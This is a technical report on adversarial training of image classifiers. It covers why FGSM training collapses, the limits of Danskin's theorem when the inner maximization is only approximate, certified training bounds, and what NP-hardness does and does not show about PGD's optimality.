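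### Why the attack stops working

During the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw gradient alignment fall from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the clean image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the box. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image.

They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, most of the ReLUs applied to this filter's output were off, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

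Curvature also explains why starting FGSM from a random point helps a little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Earlier work had instead credited the greater variety of perturbations. Reducing the step of plain FGSM from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well as the random start, with 45.35% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.60%. Random starts only raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255.

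Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments with a simple network that keeping the loss close to linear may be enough to prevent the collapse, but that training can also avoid it without high linearity.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, investigated why the loss bends. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. When the pattern was about as strong as ε, FGSM training collapsed at 4/255 and 6/255, radii at which it didn't collapse on the original images. The pattern was easy to learn but too weak to classify images robustly, so a robust network had to combine it with the content of the image. When they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, training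 never collapsed.

They propose that combining the two kinds of information requires a more curved loss. Curvature rose at first under both FGSM and PGD training. PGD training then limited it, but under FGSM training it grew until the attack failed, and the network went back to using the easy pattern alone. The FGSM-trained network's final curvature was 100 times that of the PGD-trained network. The researchers saw a similar rise in curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10, but the evidence for the rest of the mechanism comes mainly from the altered images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which the network overfits to the training perturbation as it would to the trigger of a planted backdoor.

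### Does the training loss reward the collapse?

Pan's measurements are evidence against the idea that lowering the training loss drives a network towards the collapse. He compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. He then evaluated networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights, recomputing the attack at each point. After the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the line and was no lower at the current weights than at the average.

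Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse because nothing in the training loss prevents it. In this account, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the attack's failure.

The evidence for this is good but not decisive. Pan trained with label smoothing, which mixes each correct label with the other classes and by itself keeps the loss above roughly 1.5, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.8, for example, is about a sixth of the range between those values, so it could include a modest improvement from the collapse. FGSM accuracy also doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse never lowering the training loss. A network could drift into the collapse at first, and staying there could then lower its loss.

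### Does multi-step PGD have a weaker form of the problem?

Training with two PGD steps doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Qin and colleagues got 0.0% robust accuracy with two steps at ε = 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same radius, using steps of size ε/2 and a different training schedule, but their two-step training collapsed at larger radii. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports no collapse on CIFAR-10 with two or more steps.

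Training with more steps usually doesn't collapse, but it could still weaken the attack. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack on a network trained with ten PGD steps, its accuracy fell from 54.43% to 48.79%. The accuracy of a network trained to be locally linear fell only from 53.32% to 51.14%. They suggest that ordinary adversarial training may hide some adversarial examples from gradient attacks. However, their strongest attack also targeted every wrong class in turn, so part of the drop may come from a better choice of target.

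In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, PGD missed vulnerable MNIST images on PGD-trained networks. The shortfall was large, but showing that training caused it would require a comparison with a network trained without the attack. Carlini and colleagues' exact distances allow one such comparison, in which training hadn't made the attack any less accurate on average, but it covers only one small network and an attack other than PGD.

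A more direct test would be to save the weights at many points during PGD training, compute the true maximum loss at each point with an exact solver, and record what fraction of that maximum the training attack reaches. If the fraction fell during training, part of the apparent gain in robustness would be due to the attack becoming less effective. This test is feasible only for small networks.

For larger networks, researchers can test whether perturbations computed on another network work better than those computed from the network's own gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues found. They can also run AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free random search. After Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with FGSM on altered ImageNet images, PGD found no adversarial examples for the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack did. Running more steps of the same attack is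 less informative, because PGD can level off far below the maximum.

For the same reason, PGD with few steps is a poor check of robustness. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke it. In another of his runs, accuracy on the validation images stayed high even under ten-step PGD after robustness on the test set had collapsed. Pan trained these networks with single-step attacks, so his results show that a curved loss can defeat PGD, but not that PGD training produces such a loss.

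### How far the favourable structure extends

The evidence that training helps the attack comes from particular datasets and radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training worked up to a radius of about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and failed at larger radii. On ImageNet, it didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs, but the plain version didn't. They had seen the reverse on the smaller datasets.

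Remedies also tend to stop working as ε grows. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, FGSM training at ε = 8/255 gave 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0%, but at 16/255 robust accuracy was 0% even with the detail removed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even a single-step method with added noise, designed to prevent the collapse, fails at larger ε.

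Linearity can also disappear quickly during training. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between the gradient used for the attack and the gradient at the perturbed image, which training computes anyway. In one run, the cosine began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. In Pan's runs, the agreement between the single-step and PGD directions declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images, so measuring once per epoch can miss the whole decline.

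## What happens to training when the inner maximum is only approximated?

After the attack returns a perturbation, adversarial training holds it fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s justifies this step only if the perturbation is the worst one in the threat set and no other is equally bad. If the attack misses the worst perturbation, an update can lower the training loss but raise the true worst-case loss.

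### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, write φ(θ) for the highest loss over the threat set S:

φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

To lower φ, the trainer needs its slope. This looks awkward, because the worst perturbation can move whenever θ changes. Danskin's theorem shows that the movement can be ignored. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it has three conditions:

- S is compact, which for ordinary threat sets means closed and bounded. The ℓ∞ box qualifies.
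- For every δ, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient in θ is continuous in θ and δ together.

The slope of φ in any direction h is then

φ′(θ; h) = max over the maximizers δ\* of h·∇L(θ, x + δ\*, y),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one maximizer, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of the loss at that maximizer.

ReLU networks violate the last two conditions at their kinks. Mądry and colleagues disregard this because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states a more general theorem that allows kinks, but its conditions roughly require every kink to bend upwards, and a unit that lowers the loss when it switches on creates a kink that bends downwards.

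### A step that raises the worst-case loss

Suppose the threat set contains just two perturbations, A and B, and the network has two weights, both currently 0. Near that point, the losses are

A: 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂  B: 1 + θ₁ − θ₂

Both losses are 1, so A and B are both maximizers. The table shows what an update with step size 0.1 does.

| Update | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
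| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Against A's gradient, (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Against B's gradient, (1, −1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Against (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A training step of size η on either maximizer raises the worst-case loss to 1 + η, however small η is, although a better direction exists.

This contradicts a corollary in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper, where they claim that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers φ. In their proof, they put the gradient itself into Danskin's formula, find that φ rises in that direction, and infer that it falls in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ had a gradient, but at a tie φ has a kink and can rise in both directions.

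Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* and gave a counterexample. Cevher, who also worked on that paper, gives a simpler one in the slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. In it, the maximum of θδ over δ from −1 to 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ, but no step can lower |θ|, which is already at its minimum.

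Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near ties cause the same trouble. Suppose B's loss starts at 1.05 instead of 1. B is now the only maximizer, so a small enough step against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss. But the step also raises A's loss by η, so η has to be less than 0.05, the gap between the two losses. Like Mądry and colleagues, Cevher finds that restarts end far apart at nearly the same loss, which suggests that small gaps are common.

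Theorists often avoid dealing with approximate maximization by making assumptions. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) assumes the optimal perturbation is unique, because the worst-case loss may otherwise have kinks that its methods can't handle. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) instead proves a version of Danskin's theorem that uses approximate maximizers.

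### Ties are a smaller problem than missed maxima

In the two-perturbation example, the harm from a tie lasts for one step if the attack is exact. After the update against A's gradient, B has the higher loss. The attack then returns B, and the next update brings the losses to 0.6 and 0.9, so the worst case is lower than at the start.

If the attack returns A every time, perhaps because a region of low loss separates it from B, the second update lowers A's loss to 0 and raises B's to 1.2. The training loss is now 0, but the true worst-case loss has gone up by 20%. Catastrophic overfitting shows the same pattern on real networks.

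*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) makes this precise for smooth losses. It assumes that the attack always finds a loss within s of the highest, and it allows several perturbations to tie for the highest loss. Gradient descent on the weights then reaches a point where a smoothed version of φ is nearly flat. The squared length of its gradient there is at most 4ℓs plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, where ℓ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. After long training, halving this bound on the gradient's length requires cutting s to a quarter.

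So an approximate attack is good enough if its shortfall is always small. The theorem requires the shortfall to be small for all the weights that training passes through, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack is guaranteed to achieve this for every ReLU network.

Mądry and colleagues address the case where PGD stops at a local maximum by applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller threat set S′ in which that maximum is the highest point. They conclude that the update still lowers the loss over S′ and so makes progress towards a robust model. The update does lower the loss over S′, but it does not necessarily make the network more robust. In the example, S′ contains only A, and the update lowers the loss at A but makes the network more vulnerable to B.

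A bad attack can stall training too. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with one weight θ, one ReLU and squared loss, in which the attacker picks x′ between −1 and 1 to maximize max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, with a loss of 1. At x′ = 0 the loss has zero slope in both x′ and θ, so a gradient attack can stop there, and training then leaves the weight unchanged. Both slopes are also zero at every x′ below 0, so half of all random starts leave the attack stuck.

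### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several perturbations at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the attack M times from different starting points.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss in θ for each result.
3. Among all weighted averages of these gradients, find the shortest one.
4. Step in the opposite direction.

In the example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), with weights ⅓ and ⅔. This is the direction in the last row of the table. The rule works because the shortest average v has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with every gradient in the list, so a small step lowers all M losses. The rule does not account for perturbations that none of the M attacks found.

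Latorre and colleagues report that, early in training on CIFAR-10, their method increased robustness faster than PGD did on networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (a technique that rescales the values in each layer). PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization. The researchers say current theory can't explain this.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested DDi on text classifiers, with less encouraging results. On a set of film reviews, the DDi-trained classifier kept 61% accuracy under an attack that replaces words. But its extreme overconfidence, averaging 99.97%, left the attack little signal to follow. Rescaling the logits before the attack reduced accuracy to 23%. An otherwise ordinary classifier, trained with every gradient rescaled to a fixed length as in DDi, fell from 53% to 21% in the same test. The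 overconfidence came from this gradient rescaling rather than DDi's averaging.

Strengthening the inner attack from three PGD steps per perturbation to five raised accuracy after the correction from 23% to 31%. Seven steps gave no further gain.

### What the convergence proofs bound

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training converges for ReLU networks of any depth and with any attack. They showed that at some point in training, the network's loss under the attack used is at most the lowest true worst-case loss achievable in a small region around the random starting weights, plus a small error.

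The proof borrows from online learning, where a learner faces a sequence of losses that an opponent picks. At each step the attack picks the perturbed images. Very wide networks are almost linear in their weights near the start, so gradient descent does nearly as well over the whole sequence as any fixed weights would, including W\*. On those same images, W\* can't do worse than its own worst case. Chaining the two facts together gives

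loss under the attack ≤ loss of W\* on the same images + error ≤ worst-case loss of W\* + error.

The theorem bounds the trained network's loss against the attack used in training, not its true worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues' definition of an attack even includes one that leaves every image unchanged. With that attack, the training is ordinary training, and the theorem guarantees a low loss only on clean images. With PGD, it guarantees that PGD will fail on the training images, but a stronger attack could still succeed on all of them.

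The required width is also enormous, growing like H¹⁶/e⁷, where H is the number of layers and e the allowed error. For three layers and an error of 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer if we set the remaining constants to 1. The paper's separate proof that a robust W\* exists needs a width exponential in the number of inputs. According to Mianjy and Arora, later work by Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduced this width to a polynomial, but neither paper analyses whether the attack finds good perturbations.

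Mianjy and Arora analyse training with an approximate inner maximum by combining their guarantee for PGD on two-layer leaky-ReLU networks with a convergence proof for the weights. The result holds for any width, but the data must be linearly separable with a margin larger than the attack radius, so a linear classifier would already be robust, as they acknowledge. The result also inherits the attack guarantee's margin condition, so when the leaky ReLU's slope α is ½ or less, it limits only confident errors on clean inputs.

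### Making the inner problem solvable by restricting the network

Another approach is to train only networks on which the worst perturbation is easy to compute. Yatong Bai, Tanmay Gautam and Somayeh Sojoudi did this in 2022 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, building on a reformulation by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen.

The reformulation starts from a hidden unit's on/off pattern, the set of training inputs on which the unit is on. When the pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training data is linear in its weights. The reformulation therefore lists the possible patterns, gives each its own weights, and adds linear constraints that force those weights to produce the pattern. Training then becomes a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global.

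With an attacker, the pattern also has to survive the perturbation. Bai and colleagues therefore require each unit with weight vector w to satisfy, at every training input x,

|w·x| ≥ ε‖w‖₁.

The left side is how far the unit is from switching at x, and the right side is the most an attacker can change w·x within the ℓ∞ box. No unit can then switch within the threat set of a training input. The network is linear there, so the exact worst case is given by the formula for linear classifiers from the start of this report, with ‖·‖₁ applied to the combined weights of the units that are on. That term is convex, so the min-max problem stays convex and a solver can find its global optimum.

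The restriction is severe because the hyperplane on which a unit switches must stay at least ε away from every training input. With a single input variable (and a constant term in each unit), no unit could switch between two training points less than 2ε apart. The PGD-trained MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues measured had 1,518 unstable neurons for a typical image, and this method allows none. The convex optimum is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss an unrestricted network could reach. The number of patterns also grows quickly with the dimension of the data, so in practice one samples some of them. Units that are stable on the training images may also be unstable on new ones.

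Daniel Kuelbs, Sanjay Lall and Pilanci extended the idea in 2024 to hidden units that compute a quadratic function. The network's output is then quadratic in the input, and maximizing it over an ℓ2 ball is one of the few nonconcave problems that can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Their semidefinite program has the same optimum as the original training problem, without any restriction on patterns. This approach doesn't work for the ℓ∞ box, because maximizing a quadratic over a box is NP-hard.

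### Robust weights are harder to find than attacks

Even if an exact attack took no time, training would still be hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi prove that the problem of choosing a ReLU classifier's parameters so that it is robust around one given input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if every NP question could be answered in a single step. Most theorists believe that it is strictly larger than NP.

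The difference comes from the form of the two questions. An attack exists if *some* perturbation changes the class, whereas robust parameters exist if *some* parameters keep the class the same under *every* perturbation. We can confirm a successful attack by running the network once, but to confirm that proposed parameters are robust, we have to rule out every attack, which is itself a coNP-complete problem.

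The reduction starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of true/false variables, whether some assignment to the first group makes the formula false for every assignment to the second. The first group becomes the network's parameters and the second its inputs, encoded as in Marro and Lombardi's attack theorem, so an attack succeeds exactly when it makes the formula true.

Suppose there is one parameter p and one input variable q. If the formula is "p and q", setting p to false gives a robust network, since no q can make the formula true. If the formula is "exactly one of p and q", no setting of p is robust, because the attack q = false works when p is true and q = true works when p is false.

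With an instant attack, checking each setting of p takes one call. But k such parameters have 2ᵏ settings, and each failed check gives only one counterexample, which may rule out few other settings. If a polynomial-time algorithm with such an attack could always find robust parameters, the complexity classes above NP would collapse, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

An important limitation of Marro and Lombardi's theorem is that only some of the parameters are free, each of these must be 0 or 1, and the rest of the network is fixed. The theorem also doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. If training could change every weight, it could set the output weights to zero, and the resulting constant classifier would be perfectly robust. The theorem's rule for valid parameters excludes this. (The displayed formula joins validity and robustness with "if … then", which any invalid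 parameters would satisfy, but the proof uses "and".) Awasthi and colleagues' hardness result for degree-2 classifiers avoids the problem by using training data to constrain the classifier.

The outer problem is hard in the worst case even without an attacker. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that fitting a network of just three threshold units to data is NP-complete, yet gradient descent still trains networks well. Marro and Lombardi nevertheless see the asymmetry as one reason researchers so often break new defenses. They note that "there is … for all" formulas are much harder than ordinary satisfiability problems in practice as well as in theory.

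They also describe a way around this, a defense called Counter-Attack that works when the classifier is used rather than when it is trained. It runs an attack on each incoming input and rejects the input if the attack succeeds within ε. Suppose someone perturbs an image x by at most ε to produce x′, which the classifier assigns to a different class. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different class, so an exact attack on x′ must succeed. The defender now has the NP-hard task, and an attacker who may use perturbations larger than ε faces a Σ₂ᵖ-hard one. If the defender uses a heuristic attack instead, some altered images get through.

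### Training on an upper bound

Certified training replaces the attack's loss with a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss. Since the bound is never below the true maximum, training can't lower it just by making the attack fail, and a low value proves that the network is robust on the training images. Methods such as interval bound propagation compute such a bound in polynomial time. But the bound can be far above the true maximum, and unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bound must be too high on some networks.

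Many verifiers get their bounds from the relaxed linear program that an exact solver starts with. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this relaxation replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle bounded by

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

We can work out the program's optimum on the satisfiability network by hand. At the all-½ input, each literal unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows ¼. The three literal units of a clause can then contribute ½, and the subtracted unit removes 1/6, which leaves ⅓ for the clause. No clause can exceed ⅓, so the bound for a formula with m clauses is always m/3.

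That is the true maximum if the formula is satisfiable, and the bound is the same if it isn't. For the unsatisfiable eight-clause network, the relaxation gives 8/3, which improves on the interval bound of 8 but is still above the threshold of 5/2, so it can't prove the network robust. A better linear program solver wouldn't help, because the triangle is already the tightest convex region for a single unit.

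Hadi Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations to optimality on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and found that the optimal solutions barely narrowed the gap between PGD and the faster, cruder bounds. Solvers can overcome the barrier by considering several neurons jointly or by branching on unstable ones, but branching can take exponential time.

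Training to lower a loose upper bound pushes the weights towards networks on which the bound is tight. These networks have few unstable neurons and are less accurate. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* uses a weighted average of the attack's loss, which is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the certified loss, which is an upper bound. This recovers some accuracy, but the average can fall on either side of the maximum, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the finished network.

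The accuracy lost with certified training is clearest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The better of Ladner and colleagues' two certified networks from 2026 is provably robust on 35.49% of images, while Qin and colleagues' 16-step PGD network kept 46.14% accuracy under a strong attack. The gap is wider on unaltered images, where the certified network is 57% accurate and the PGD network is 87% accurate. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered images and 74% under attack, using far more computation and training data.

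Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so it doesn't prove the ranking. Qin and colleagues' network would be truly robust on only 35.49% of images if the attack had missed about 21% of the vulnerable ones. That is within the range that Tjeng and colleagues measured for PGD on MNIST networks, although Qin and colleagues used a stronger attack. For the 2024 network, the attack would have had to miss about two thirds of the vulnerable images.

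## Does NP-hardness refute the claim that a training attack is effectively optimal?

Sinha and colleagues took the NP-hardness of the inner maximization as a sign that fast heuristics like PGD face difficulties. Whether that follows depends on what someone means by calling PGD effectively optimal. There are at least four possible claims:

- PGD is exact on every network.
- PGD is near-optimal on every network, meaning that it always reaches some fixed share of the highest loss.
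- PGD is near-optimal on the networks that adversarial training produces.
- No attacker with realistic resources can do better than PGD.

### Exact on every network

The case against this claim has three premises:

1. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in the threat set is NP-hard.
2. PGD runs in polynomial time, as long as the numbers of steps and restarts grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.
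3. P ≠ NP.

If all three premises hold, PGD misses the worst perturbation on some networks. The reductions prove premise 1, PGD as engineers run it satisfies premise 2, and most researchers accept premise 3. Random starts require a slightly stronger assumption, NP ≠ RP, because an attack that fails on one run might succeed on another. Under that assumption, no polynomial number of restarts gives PGD at least a 50% chance of success on every network that has an adversarial example.

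The 4-cycle network already refutes the claim without any assumption, since PGD often stops at half the maximum there. But an engineer could add a special routine for 4-cycles. NP-hardness implies that no such repair will ever be enough. Whatever anyone adds to PGD, if the result still runs in polynomial time, it fails on infinitely many networks. (If it failed on only finitely many, a lookup table could handle them.)

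### Near-optimal on every network

The NP-hardness in premise 1 is not enough to refute the claim that a training attack is effectively optimal, because a problem can be NP-hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. Finding the largest cut of a graph is one such problem, as Goemans and Williamson showed. For ReLU networks, however, Froese and colleagues proved that approximation is hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack guarantees any fixed fraction of the maximum output. The argument works if this theorem replaces premise 1.

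### Near-optimal on the networks that training produces

NP-hardness refutes this claim only if training produces networks on which the problem is hard, and none of the hardness theorems shows that it does. An NP-hard problem can become easy when restricted to some of its instances, and trained networks are a tiny part of all ReLU networks. Soltanalian's theorem about noisy weights doesn't show this either, because the network to which the noise is added still encodes a formula.

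Marro and Lombardi still expect their theorems to matter in practice, partly because neural networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas. But a network with the capacity to encode a hard problem may learn something much simpler when trained on photographs of cats and trucks.

A theorist could close part of the gap with a different kind of reduction, one that turns a formula into a training set. Adversarial training on that set would produce a network whose worst perturbation solves the formula. Awasthi and colleagues' hardness proof for degree-2 classifiers works in a similar way. But even such a theorem for ReLU networks would cover only contrived training sets.

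The hardness of a problem also doesn't determine whether PGD fails on it. The 200-cycle network is easy to attack, yet PGD stops far below its maximum. The satisfiability network of a random formula can be easy to attack well, even though its maximum appears hard to certify. So a proof that trained networks are hard instances would not show that PGD does badly on them. Measuring PGD's failures gives more direct evidence, and on five small networks it missed 11% to 43% of the vulnerable images.

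### One network of fixed size

NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of networks, but an engineer trains one network of a fixed size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. In principle, a program could look up the worst perturbation of each one in a table. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) points out that, under existing theory, all instances up to a fixed size count as solvable in constant time.

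This doesn't help an attacker, because nobody could build the table, but it means we can't use asymptotic theory to determine how long a search takes on a particular network. We would need a statement such as "every program smaller than a gigabyte takes at least 10²⁵ steps on most test images", and nobody knows how to prove such a statement about a trained network.

Satisfiability can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the embodiment of worst-case hardness, but also as an essential tool for solving a wide variety of problems. A breakthrough around 2000 improved satisfiability solvers by orders of magnitude.

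Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows on industrial formulas. Each formula encodes the question of whether a hardware design can go wrong within K steps. They generated a formula for every K from 1 to 100 in each of 766 problem families, and timed a modern solver on all 76,600. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148. They could not classify the remaining 17.

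Neither the ratio of clauses to variables nor two standard measures of how the variables are connected separated the linear families from the exponential ones. A better predictor was whether the solver could summarize its work on one part of a formula in a short list of facts before moving on to the next. Scrambling the formulas in linear families made the solver slower, so the difficulty depends on the solver as well as on the problem. Zhang and colleagues also switched off several of the solver's standard features, and some of the exponential families might be easier with those features on.

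Someone reasoning from NP-completeness alone would have expected all 766 families to be hard, but only roughly a fifth were. These solvers search exhaustively and can prove that no solution exists, so they resemble α,β-CROWN more than PGD. Their success gives some hope for exact attacks on trained networks, but it is little evidence about gradient attacks.

### Failing to find and proving absence

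Schwardt and Budich (2025), in *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints*, note that solvers can often handle practical problems with millions of variables but fail on much smaller random formulas. They generated random 3-SAT formulas that are guaranteed to be satisfiable and have 4.27 clauses per variable, the ratio at which such formulas are hardest to solve.

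WalkSAT, a well-known heuristic, starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes a variable in some unsatisfied clause, usually the one whose change breaks the fewest other clauses. In 1,000 runs of 300,000 changes each on one formula with 1,000 variables, it never got below three unsatisfied clauses. YalSAT, which won a competition track for random formulas in 2017, performed similarly. Kissat, a leading exhaustive solver, also appeared unable to solve the formula.

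Schwardt and Budich had noticed that WalkSAT's dead ends contain more clauses with two or three true literals than real solutions do, so they then gave the search rule a small preference for changes that leave fewer literals true. The new heuristic solved the formula, although a thousand failed runs and the results of two other solvers had suggested that it had no solution.

The same formula shows that "near-optimal" can be ambiguous. It has 4,270 clauses, so WalkSAT's best assignment would reach 99.93% of the maximum output in the satisfiability network. If the classifier switches class only at a higher output, an attack this close to the maximum still finds no adversarial example.

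Hardness bears more clearly on what anyone can prove about PGD. Finding one better perturbation proves that PGD fell short on an image. To confirm that PGD came close to the maximum, we need an upper bound on the loss that is nearly as low as the loss PGD reached. Unless NP = coNP, some robust networks have no short proof that they are robust. PGD could therefore be optimal on a trained network without anyone being able to confirm it.

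### Is it enough to resist gradient attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is as strong as any gradient attack. If it is, they suggested, resisting PGD may be enough even without proof that it finds the worst perturbation, because practitioners solve the vast majority of machine learning optimization problems with gradient methods. They based their attacker on cryptography's polynomial-time attacker, but defined it by its access to gradients instead of its running time, because researchers did not yet understand the complexity of many machine learning problems.

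Their best networks kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who didn't know the networks' weights, well above the accuracy they kept against attacks that used the weights.

NP-hardness can't refute the claim that no realistic attacker does better than PGD, because it also limits every other efficient attacker. Refuting it requires a better attack. Awasthi and colleagues' semidefinite attack and α,β-CROWN both found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which refutes the claim for particular networks and PGD settings.

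Hardness might instead support the claim, because the perturbations that PGD misses do no harm in practice if no one else can find them either. Cryptographers reason this way, but they have two things that NP-hardness doesn't provide.

### Hard on average, and a key that only one side holds

A user of RSA encryption picks two large random primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product can read the user's messages, but no fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer is publicly known.

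RSA needs almost every product of two large random primes to be hard to factor, because each user's security depends on one such product. NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) treats it as an open question whether worst-case hardness implies that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on average, and much of cryptography depends on them.

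The natural way to prove that worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness would be a reduction that solves any instance of an NP-complete problem by querying an algorithm that works only on average. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that this is unlikely to work if the reduction has to choose all its queries in advance. Such a reduction would put NP inside coNP/poly, roughly meaning that "no" answers to NP problems have short proofs, given some advice that depends only on the size of the instance. According to *Average-Case Complexity*, every problem whose worst-case hardness is known to yield secure cryptography lies in both NP and coNP, and so is unlikely to be NP-hard. Cryptographers therefore don't rely on NP-hardness for security.

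The RSA user also has a key: she knows the factors because she chose them before multiplying, so only an attacker has to factor the product. An engineer doing adversarial training has no such advantage over an attacker who knows the weights. Both face the same search on the same network, and the engineer needs the answer in order to train, so the hardness of the search burdens the defender too.

### A classifier that computational hardness does protect

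In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them except with negligible extra probability.

They start from any classifier h that small changes can fool, and use digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The construction works as follows:

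1. For each input x, the source of the data generates a fresh pair of keys, signs x with the private key, and attaches the signature and the public key to x.
2. An error-correcting code spreads the public key over many bits, so that an attacker can't replace it with another key without changing a large number of them.
3. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier returns h(x). If not, it rejects the input.

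The attacker may change a limited number of bits. Suppose changing 5 bits of x fools h. After those changes, the old signature is no longer valid, and an efficient attacker can't forge a new one. But an attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one works. Because signatures are short, the attack changes only a few bits, at most 5 plus the length of the signature.

Efficient attackers still fail when they are allowed to change many more bits than this, up to a fixed fraction of the encoded key. An attack that returns every input unchanged is about as good on this classifier as any efficient attack, although it is far from optimal.

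The result doesn't depend on the classifier being able to reject inputs. In a second construction, the label records whether an input carries a valid signature, and the input contains many copies of the signature. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid and 0 otherwise. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy and turn any 0 into a 1, which raises the error rate from 0 to ½. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, because they can't forge a signature, and turning a 1 into a 0 would mean spoiling every copy, which takes more changes than they are allowed.

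Both constructions assume that some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert, and this hardness makes the short signatures possible. Both also measure perturbations by the number of changed bits instead of the ℓ∞ norm.

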